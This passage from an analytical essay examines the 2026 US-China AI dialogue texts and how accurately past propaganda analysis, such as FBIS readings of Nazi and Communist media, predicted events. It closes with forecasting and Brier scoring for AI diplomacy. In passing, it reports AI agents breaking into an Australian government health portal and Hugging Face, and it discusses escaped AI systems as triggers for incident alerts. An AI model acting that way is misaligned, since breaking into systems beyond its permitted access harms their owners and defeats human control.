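The rest of the AI passage is almost word for word the same. Diplomats may have agreed on it line by line, or Xinhua's translators may have borrowed the White House's wording, since the White House published first. Three hours earlier, Xinhua had published another English version, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), with a "next round" of dialogue and a "trade council" where the later one has a "next exchange" and a "Board of Trade". Both versions describe the same Chinese release, so an analyst should also ignore differences this small between US and Chinese statements.

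The shared sentences are the best evidence of what both governments would accept in September, and they commit the governments to very little. Neither text defines an incident, requires anyone to report one, or identifies who would take the call. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and notes that nobody had explained what would justify using it.

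Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". The White House went further, saying the leaders had agreed to use it. A Chinese spokesperson responded that Beijing "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* noted that China had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account.

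Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". When Phoenix TV reported on a speech by Bessent in November, it put the Chinese for "super intelligence" in quotation marks. The ministry's answer was a polite refusal that let Trump keep his version. Washington uses the new term for everything it used to call AI, so the two texts describe the same channel. The dispute would matter more if "SI incidents" covered only systems smarter than people, because the channel would then cover almost nothing that has happened so far.

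**The United Nations.** On September 28 Guo said that China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo had been asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough for the whole world, which made that answer likely. The position is real, but Beijing had already taken it in 2024. Guo also said that China would keep talking to the United States through the dialogue "and other channels", so Beijing does not insist on using the UN for bilateral business.

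**Misuse.** In 2024 misuse was an American complaint. In September 2026 Xi said that the two sides could "jointly prevent abuse and misuse" (Sputnik, *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits*, 2026), and Foreign Minister Wang Yi listed this among the things the leaders had agreed on (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Beijing had moved closer to sharing Bessent's concern about non-state actors. Xi also said that the two countries should use their strengths "rather than erecting mutual barriers", probably a complaint about chip controls.

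Before the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

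Trump spoke two weeks after Dario Amodei had asked American labs to slow down, so he may have been addressing those labs as much as Beijing. His audience matters less here, because he gave the same reason in May and in September, that America is ahead and he wants to keep it there. That is a reason to oppose any limit on development, but a much weaker reason to oppose an alert channel, since a government can warn a rival that an AI system has escaped without explaining how the system works.

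### November: "human control" and "guardrails"

Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes Wang Yi telling two visiting Americans on October 23 that China and the United States had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well and keep it under human control. Xi had said nearly the same thing at the White House a month earlier. Wang's new point was that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", but he was hosting a forum on global governance, where a foreign minister would be expected to say something like that.

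Bessent was again more specific than Trump. In a speech in New York on November 10, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These prepared remarks carry more weight than his television interviews. Phoenix TV's Chinese summary, published by ifeng as *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), translated "best practices" as 规范, which usually means norms or standards. Chinese readers could have thought that Washington had proposed common rules.

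The chip rule of November 15 and an AI declaration that the United States signed with nine other countries both gave Beijing reason to be annoyed just before the Shenzhen summit. Beijing complained without putting the summit at risk. When a reporter asked on November 16 whether the declaration would affect the summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning criticized "closed, exclusive" circles in AI but said of the summit only that the two sides were in touch, according to Yicai, a Shanghai business news outlet.

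Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the readout of the November 19 meeting, has one sentence on AI. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout left out the earlier line about mutual barriers, though Washington had put up a new barrier four days before. On the day of the meeting, the commerce ministry said that China "firmly opposes" recent American trade restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. Beijing was still complaining, but through the ministry that handles trade, while keeping the leaders' meeting friendly.

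On November 20 Trump told reporters at the White House that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move and noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would be. The move was not entirely new, since Trump had already wanted "some guardrails" in May.

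The remark had an obvious audience at home, where technology outages had just led Trump to replace the White House cyber director and midterm voters had turned against data centers. Xinhua's readout doesn't mention guardrails, and "joint guardrails" may be Trump's name for Xi's sentence about human control. The remark also doesn't reverse what Trump said in September, because rules against misuse could count as guardrails without slowing anyone down. At the Shenzhen summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so he may be open to an arrangement between the two governments while rejecting the UN-centered one that Beijing prefers.

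After the trip, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. In November 2024 the two governments had affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a much narrower commitment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents, so the broader commitment would be a major concession for Beijing.

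In May, Bessent was right that the talks would happen but described them more ambitiously than Beijing did. Judging by that case, the presidents probably discussed human control of weapons, and Beijing probably did not accept Bessent's wording. This inference rests on only one earlier case, and a Chinese text that used the word "military" would overturn it.

### Did the November session take place?

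United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for November 27, within the trade consultation mechanism. No readout from either government seems to have reached the English-language press by early December, and it isn't clear whether the session was held.

China usually reports such meetings quickly. The trade council met on November 13, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026) covered it the next day. An agriculture working group met on November 23 and 24, and the ministry described the meeting on November 25, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The Chinese press reported the September AI talks before that week's consultations had ended.

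That is three prompt reports out of three. Adding one imaginary omission and one imaginary inclusion, as before, gives a 20% chance of silence after a session that took place. If the session was postponed, the chance of silence was perhaps 95%. An analyst who had thought it 80% likely that the session would happen on schedule should now lower that estimate to about 46%. The estimate should stay closer to 80% for anyone who thinks that AI is more sensitive than soybeans, or that a Chinese-language report may not have been translated.

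The wording of the September texts also lets both governments say they kept their promise. They promised an "exchange", which The Korea Times took to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. According to the Taiwanese report, the next round is due in the fourth quarter, so it could be held as late as December 31. Missing the date would therefore not embarrass either side much.

### How specialists read the texts

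Most of the specialists quoted in the press work in Washington, and they broadly agree that an alert channel is achievable but a treaty is not. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks. This fits Trump's remarks, which mention the lead almost every time he discusses the dialogue. It also implies that he might become less willing to talk if Chinese models caught up.

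Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. VOA also reports that Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the realistic goal is to begin a conversation about how each side sees the risks. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, gave the same results more weight. He told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable. McGuire was judging what the dialogue might achieve on AI, while Wang was judging what it might do for the relationship. Geopolitechs saw much the same difference between the two governments in 2024.

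The most useful comments covered details missing from the texts. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country. OpenAI's agents had recently breached an Australian government health portal and Hugging Face. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks.

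Without such rules, a government that sincerely wants to warn its rival about an escaped system may learn of the escape from a newspaper. It is also unclear how either government would convince the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack, a question the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

### Estimates and tests for Miami

The estimates below are judgments about what each government would accept by June 30, 2027. The last column gives the chance that either government's text after the Miami summit will contain the evidence described.

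| Subject | Washington | Beijing | Test in Miami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary alerts about serious incidents | 90% | 85% | Either text mentions the channel again (70%) |
| A written duty to report defined incidents | 25% | 25% | Either text names the offices at each end or defines an incident (20%) |
| A joint limit on developing frontier models | 3% | 5% | Either text has a threshold or a date for a limit (2%) |
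| AI talks that continue with no relief on chips | 95% | 80% | The Chinese text ties the dialogue to export controls (10%) |

Both governments have put the incident notification channel in official texts, and Beijing kept mentioning AI risks after the chip rule. Moving from voluntary to mandatory alerts is much harder, because it needs company reporting rules in both countries and Trump has said that he doesn't want to "open it up". If the Miami texts repeat the September sentence unchanged, the 25% estimate should fall a little, since officials will have had nearly three months to fill in the details.

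Neither government has published anything close to a cap on training. Xi's phrase about human control states an aim but gives nobody a duty. Trump said that Beijing also wants to leave AI where it is, and no Chinese text contradicts him, although Beijing rarely corrects him in public. "Joint guardrails" could still lead to something concrete. A Miami text listing forbidden uses would support Trump's version of the Shenzhen meeting, but it would not limit development.

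Beijing's conduct on chips is more informative than its complaints. It objected to chip controls in Geneva, in September and again in November, but it agreed to the incident channel without getting any relief, and Xi met Trump four days after the new rule. Trump said on November 20 that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. Older chips may not be much of a concession, since Bessent told CNBC that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under license.

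The missing session could change this estimate, because Beijing may have postponed it over the chip rule. A government that made chip relief a condition of talking might let such a session lapse 60% of the time, and one that didn't might do so 25% of the time for ordinary reasons. On those assumptions, confirmation that the session didn't take place would raise the chance that Beijing ties the dialogue to chips from 20% to about 38%. A Chinese readout showing that it was held on November 27, twelve days after the rule, would lower the chance below 20%.

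## How often such readings have proved right

The Miami summit will soon test the forecasts about the AI dialogue, but an analyst has to decide now how far to trust them. The obvious guide is how accurate past readings of statements have been. Governments have paid for such readings for more than 80 years, but hardly anyone has systematically checked how often they were right.

### Scoring the wartime analysts

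In 1941 the US Federal Communications Commission set up a service, soon known as the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service (FBIS), to record and interpret foreign radio. Its German section tried to infer from Nazi broadcasts what German leaders believed and intended. In *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), Alexander George, one of the section's analysts, compared its inferences with captured German documents, mainly the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology*, a 1988 CIA memo on the history of the work, reports that George concluded 81% of the inferences were accurate.

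The analysts reasoned backward from changes in the broadcasts to what the propagandists wanted to achieve, and from that to what the leaders must have expected or planned. Harold Graves, who helped run the service, explained this to Congress in 1944 with a story about a boy who has been in a fight. Asked who won, the boy says his opponent didn't fight fair, so we know he lost. German radio's atrocity stories could likewise mean that the war was going badly for Germany.

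The 81% covers only the inferences that George could score. George (1956) likewise notes that he chose the cases in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* because historical records allowed some check. Suppose the analysts made 100 inferences and the records settled 60 of them. At 81%, about 49 of the 60 were right. If only about half of the other 40 were right, overall accuracy was about 69%.

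Deciding whether an inference had proved right also took judgment. One inference from the spring of 1943 was that Germany would not launch another huge summer offensive in Russia. A "Washington" appraisal that reached Eisenhower's headquarters in late May predicted an attack on a "monstrous" scale, but German documents supported the inference. Hitler's order of March 13 mentioned only taking the initiative in certain sectors, and Goebbels wrote on May 7 of a limited offensive toward Kursk. Hitler attacked there on July 5. George counts the inference as confirmed because the attack was much smaller than the offensives of the previous two summers. But Kursk became one of the largest tank battles in history, so a stricter judge could have marked the inference wrong.

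Some confirmations were indirect. German broadcasts to Brazil changed in 1942, and in May of that year Hitler approved a U-boat attack in Brazilian waters for August. Five Brazilian ships were sunk on August 15, and Brazil declared war a week later. George found no document linking the broadcasts to the attack.

Two cases went less well, according to the CIA's review of Alexander L. George's book *Propaganda Analysis*. In 1942, nobody told the American analysts to look for signs that Germany was worried about North Africa, where the Allies were about to land. They were studying the right broadcasts, but they kept searching them for German fears of a landing in northern Europe.

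The other case was Germany's V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets that it later fired at London. British analysts assumed that Goebbels would not promise his own people a new weapon that didn't exist, because their disappointment would hurt him. They also assumed he would not start promising revenge too long before he could deliver it, which let them estimate when it would come. The Americans did less well with the same propaganda.

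The British reasoning assumed that Goebbels had to prepare his public, but leaders often don't have to. They have good reason to prepare people for a shock, such as an unexpected declaration of war, but can announce a victory or a larger food ration without warning. If they doubt that an offensive will succeed, they may avoid raising hopes. CIA reviewers credited George with recognizing that leaders may skip the preparation. When they do, propaganda analysis is better at explaining an action afterward than at predicting it.

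George was also evaluating his own former section, and he already knew the outcomes. As of 1988, nobody had published a comparable study of the FBIS analysts who covered other countries. The 81% is the best figure available for this kind of work, but it covers only one team's readings of one enemy.

### Single successes

The first analytic report from FBIS appeared on December 6, 1941. Mercado, in *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, quotes its observation that Tokyo's radio had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was making no appeals for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The change in the broadcasts was real, but the report didn't predict an attack, and the American armed forces had already received a war warning in late November.

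A better example comes from Korea. On November 1, 1950, less than two weeks after Chinese troops began crossing into the country, FBIS analysts estimated their number at no fewer than 100,000, while other intelligence organizations were reporting 18,000. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021) recounts that the analysts had relied only on an unusual propaganda campaign in China. Beijing presumably would not have started a campaign on that scale to explain a small detachment of volunteers. By the end of the month, China had roughly 300,000 troops in Korea.

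Not everyone at the CIA, which by then ran FBIS, was persuaded. Its Office of Current Intelligence thought that propaganda analysts should only describe the direction of propaganda, and called further conclusions "dangerous". A RAND Corporation study supported drawing such conclusions, and recommended that propaganda analysts work separately from political analysts so that their findings would count as independent evidence. This was sensible advice, because a propaganda analyst who already knows the embassy's view may read it into the newspaper.

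Other claimed successes are weaker. Internal reviews concluded that propaganda analysis would have predicted Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet bloc in 1948, perhaps weeks ahead, and possibly the Berlin blockade. Terrazas makes clear that the reviews reached these conclusions in hindsight. Someone who knows that an event happened can usually find hints of it in old newspapers, and nobody counted the similar hints that were followed by no such event.

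### The Sino-Soviet split

China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance in 1950, and for years most Western officials treated them as one bloc. According to the CIA memo, analysts at FBIS and the CIA's Foreign Documents Division played an important part in recognizing early signs of conflict between the two countries. They worked largely from the Communist press, where the two parties still proclaimed their unity.

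The Chinese and Soviet Communist parties could not attack each other openly, so each criticized a stand-in. In April 1960 the Chinese party's journal, *Red Flag*, published "Long Live Leninism", which denounced Yugoslav "revisionists" for views that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, largely shared. Moscow in turn attacked Albania, China's ally. The Soviet Union withdrew its technical advisers from China that summer, and by 1963 the two parties were denouncing each other by name.

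Colleagues doubted the analysts partly because the evidence looked slight. An official who read only one issue of *Red Flag* saw an attack on Yugoslavia. Only someone who knew the earlier articles could see that the charges fitted Khrushchev better. Decades later, the memo's author, a former analyst, also found that conclusions that seemed obvious inside the service failed to convince readers who didn't share its assumptions about how Communist media worked.

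How much evidence each side had seen also mattered. Suppose an official in the late 1950s thought there was a 5% chance of a serious split. One article that was five times as likely to appear if there was a split as if there wasn't would raise that to only 21%, so the official could reasonably remain skeptical. An analyst who started at the same 5% but had also found a second, independent sign of the same strength could just as reasonably put the chance at 57%.

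Some people who doubted the Sino-Soviet split held a theory that no newspaper article could refute. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, took seriously a Soviet defector's claim that the two countries were staging the quarrel to fool the West, which would make every new insult part of the act. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, which was evidence that the split was real.

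The case is impressive because the analysts held an unpopular view for years and turned out to be right, but it is also famous for that reason, so it may not be typical.

### Harsh words that no action followed

From 1958 China issued numbered "serious warnings" about American planes and ships that it said had entered its territory, and Russian speakers still call an empty threat "China's last warning". When the foreign ministry issued the 496th in 1971, an analyst could safely assume that China would not retaliate, according to the CIA memo, because it had not done so after the previous 495. Adding one imaginary retaliation and one imaginary non-retaliation to that record puts the chance of retaliation at about 1 in 500.

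By contrast, China's warnings to Vietnam in December 1978 included threats that, according to FBIS files, it had not used since it attacked India in 1962. The memo's author writes that expecting an attack on Vietnam was "not rash". That is a fair judgment, but it doesn't establish that anyone forecast the attack at the time.

A record of empty threats can also lead observers to dismiss a real one. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt declared 1971 the "year of decision" in the conflict with Israel, and the year passed without a war. When he said publicly in the spring of 1973 that a new battle was inevitable, many observers had stopped taking him seriously. Israel did go on alert that spring, but no attack came. Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, and Israeli intelligence had considered war unlikely until the last day. The rule for the 496th warning would have given the wrong answer here, because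 Sadat had changed his mind without changing his wording nearly as much.

Russia's public statements gave conflicting signals before its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In July 2021 Vladimir Putin published an essay denying that Ukrainians were a separate people, and in December Moscow published demands that NATO was certain to reject. Meanwhile, Russian officials insisted that they planned no invasion. The French and Ukrainian governments doubted that Putin would invade. The American and British governments correctly predicted that he would, but they had intelligence on Russian plans as well as satellite pictures of the troops. Anyone relying only on public statements would have had to guess which statements to believe.

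### Statistical tests

Several studies have compared large sets of public statements with what happened next. They measure different things, so their figures can't be combined into a single accuracy rate.

Parties keep their election promises more often than their reputation suggests. Robert Thomson and colleagues (2017) checked more than 20,000 campaign pledges from 12 countries and found that many parties that entered government were highly likely to carry out their pledges, particularly when they governed alone. This finding is useful for reading a government's domestic promises on AI, but manifestos are a better guide than a minister's remarks at a summit because parties write them knowing that voters and opponents will quote them later.

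The psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock (1977) scored diplomatic messages between governments for complexity, meaning how far they recognized more than one side of an issue and connected the sides. Messages in the crises that led to war in 1914 and 1950 were simpler than those in three crises that ended peacefully. Five crises are far too few to establish a rule. Leaders may also start using simpler language after other events have made war likely, so the change in wording could be a late symptom of the approach to war.

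David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina (2012) studied what company executives said on earnings calls, and labeled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to its accounts. Models based on the executives' choice of words did 6% to 16% better than random guessing. That advantage is real but small, so an analyst who thinks a lab's chief executive "sounds evasive" on a podcast should probably give that impression little weight.

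The Policy Change Index, built by Weifeng Zhong and Julian TszKin Chan, automated part of the FBIS analysts' job. They trained a program on five years of *People's Daily* to predict which articles would appear on the front page, then tested it on the next few months. When the program suddenly did worse, the editors' priorities had probably changed. Analysts don't have to know in advance which phrases matter. The index rose around major turning points such as the economic reforms of the late 1970s, but there have been few turning points on that scale, and Zhong and Chan already knew when they had occurred.

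The closest modern equivalent to George's study is by David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), who scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very accurate. The analysts erred mainly by being less confident than their record justified. They could draw on secret sources as well as public statements, so the study doesn't show how much the statements contributed to their accuracy.

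### Language models as readers

Language models make it easy to analyze every statement an institution has published. In 2025 Agam Shah and colleagues released a collection of statements from 25 central banks, with 25,000 sentences labeled by people for whether they leaned toward higher or lower interest rates, whether they looked forward, and how certain they were. Models trained on all the banks together did better than models trained on one. But the models predicted the labels human readers had chosen, so even a model that matched every label might not be able to predict what a bank would do at its next meeting.

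Another project from 2025, UNBench, came closer to predicting decisions. It tested language models on three decades of UN Security Council records, with tasks that included predicting how members would vote and whether the Council would adopt a draft resolution. The Council adopts more than nine in ten of the drafts it votes on, so raw accuracy on the adoption task means almost nothing unless it is compared with the accuracy of a program that always answers "adopted".

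A second problem with historical tests is that a model trained on text from after the vote may have memorized the result. To test whether a model can predict events from a statement, researchers have to use events that happened after its training data ended and keep it from looking up the answer.

Models are probably most useful for finding statements that a person should read. Suppose a ministry publishes 1,000 statements, 50 of which soften its usual wording, and the model judges each one correctly 90% of the time. It finds 45 of the 50 but also flags 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. Rereading those 140 statements takes an analyst much less time than reading all 1,000, but reporting every flag as a change in policy would produce mostly false reports.

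### Why AI statements may be harder to read

FBIS analysts had files on Communist public statements that went back 40 years or more in some areas. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, and their statements on slowing AI development are mostly a few months old. When the record covers only six months, a phrase that appears for the first time is not yet much of a departure.

The older method also assumed that leaders controlled the media and used them deliberately, so any deviation meant something. The CIA memo was written when Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening control of the Soviet press, and its author saw that the assumption was failing as unusual articles became common. The assumption fits AI labs even less well, since researchers argue with company policy on social media and executives improvise on podcasts. The memo suggested studying the "gatekeepers", the people who decide what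 gets published, and working out their new rules. For a lab, that means learning which posts the lawyers and the chief executive approve.

A deeper problem is that George's method infers a policy from a text, and there may be no settled policy to infer. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was restricting some models while opposing regulation in general, so an analyst who inferred a settled American position from its statements would have been wrong. Labs also revise their views as models improve. A correct reading of Anthropic's position in 2024 could have become wrong by 2026, once Claude was writing most of the company's code, without anyone lying.

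Only a few leaders at the AI labs are outspoken, which both helps and hinders analysts. Dario Amodei publishes long essays, so analysts have far more of his reasoning than FBIS ever had of Stalin's. But one person can change direction faster than a party bureaucracy, and a resignation can make what analysts have learned about that person useless.

Other differences favor the modern reader. George had to wait for an army to capture the documents, and an English edition of Goebbels's diaries appeared only in 1948. Anthropic's draft bill leaked about a month after Amodei's September essay. Securities filings make companies legally liable for some of their claims, and lawsuits bring out private messages. When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. In March 2024, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, it released a January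 2016 email in which its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told him that it was "totally OK to not share the science" once AI came closer. Anyone who had taken the founding statement as a permanent commitment had read too much into it. However, companies in a lawsuit choose which emails to publish, so this evidence is more selective than captured archives.

Statements about AI are also tested quickly. On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised access for outside evaluators, and the terms were public by October 15. Analysts of the Sino-Soviet split waited years to learn whether their readings were right.

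George's 81% accuracy rate is probably too high for AI. The record is shorter, labs and governments are less disciplined in what they say, and outside scoring of the companies' White House pledges shows that many of their promises can't be checked. Any lower figure would be a guess, because nobody seems to have scored a large set of readings of AI statements. Analysts can start to build one by scoring their own readings.

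### Keeping score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures a forecast's error once its deadline has passed. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

Analysts also need a baseline to compare their forecasts with. In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), simple rules that projected the past forward did at least as well as most of the 284 experts whose forecasts he had collected over about two decades. For AI diplomacy, one such rule is that the next summit's texts will contain as little about AI as the Shenzhen readout did. Under this rule, each of the four Miami events might get a 5% chance.

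Suppose a Miami text mentions the incident channel again and none of the other three events happens.

| Event in a Miami text | Analyst's forecast | Simple rule | Analyst's error | Rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the incident channel | 70% | 5% | 0.090 | 0.903 |
| Names the offices or defines an incident | 20% | 5% | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| Sets a threshold or date for a limit | 2% | 5% | 0.000 | 0.003 |
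| Ties the dialogue to export controls | 10% | 5% | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.035 | 0.228 |

The analyst scores much better than the rule. But if no text mentions the channel either, the analyst's score worsens to 0.135 and the rule's improves to 0.0025. The result would depend on one sentence in a press release, so Miami alone can't show which is better.

Even a good record takes a long time to establish. A reader who is really right 80% of the time will usually be right on between 64% and 96% of 25 independent forecasts, and on between 72% and 88% of 100. Four forecasts about one summit are not independent, because the mood at the summit affects all of them.

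The choice of rule also matters. "Policy stays as it is" would have correctly predicted that Washington would not license AI models in 2026 and that neither government would agree to cap training. It would have missed Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, the ban on federal use of Claude, and the US-China incident channel. Both an analyst and the rule will get excellent Brier scores on a list filled with questions where change is very unlikely, such as whether there will be a treaty by Friday.

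An analyst can test whether reading statements helps by recording a probability both before and after reading each one. In the earlier example, the analyst gave the invented government a 30% chance of accepting incident notification before its spokesperson spoke and 56% afterward. Reading the statement reduces the squared error from 0.49 to 0.19 if the government signs, but raises it from 0.09 to 0.31 if it refuses. The average difference between the two errors over a few dozen statements measures how much the reading added to what the analyst already knew.
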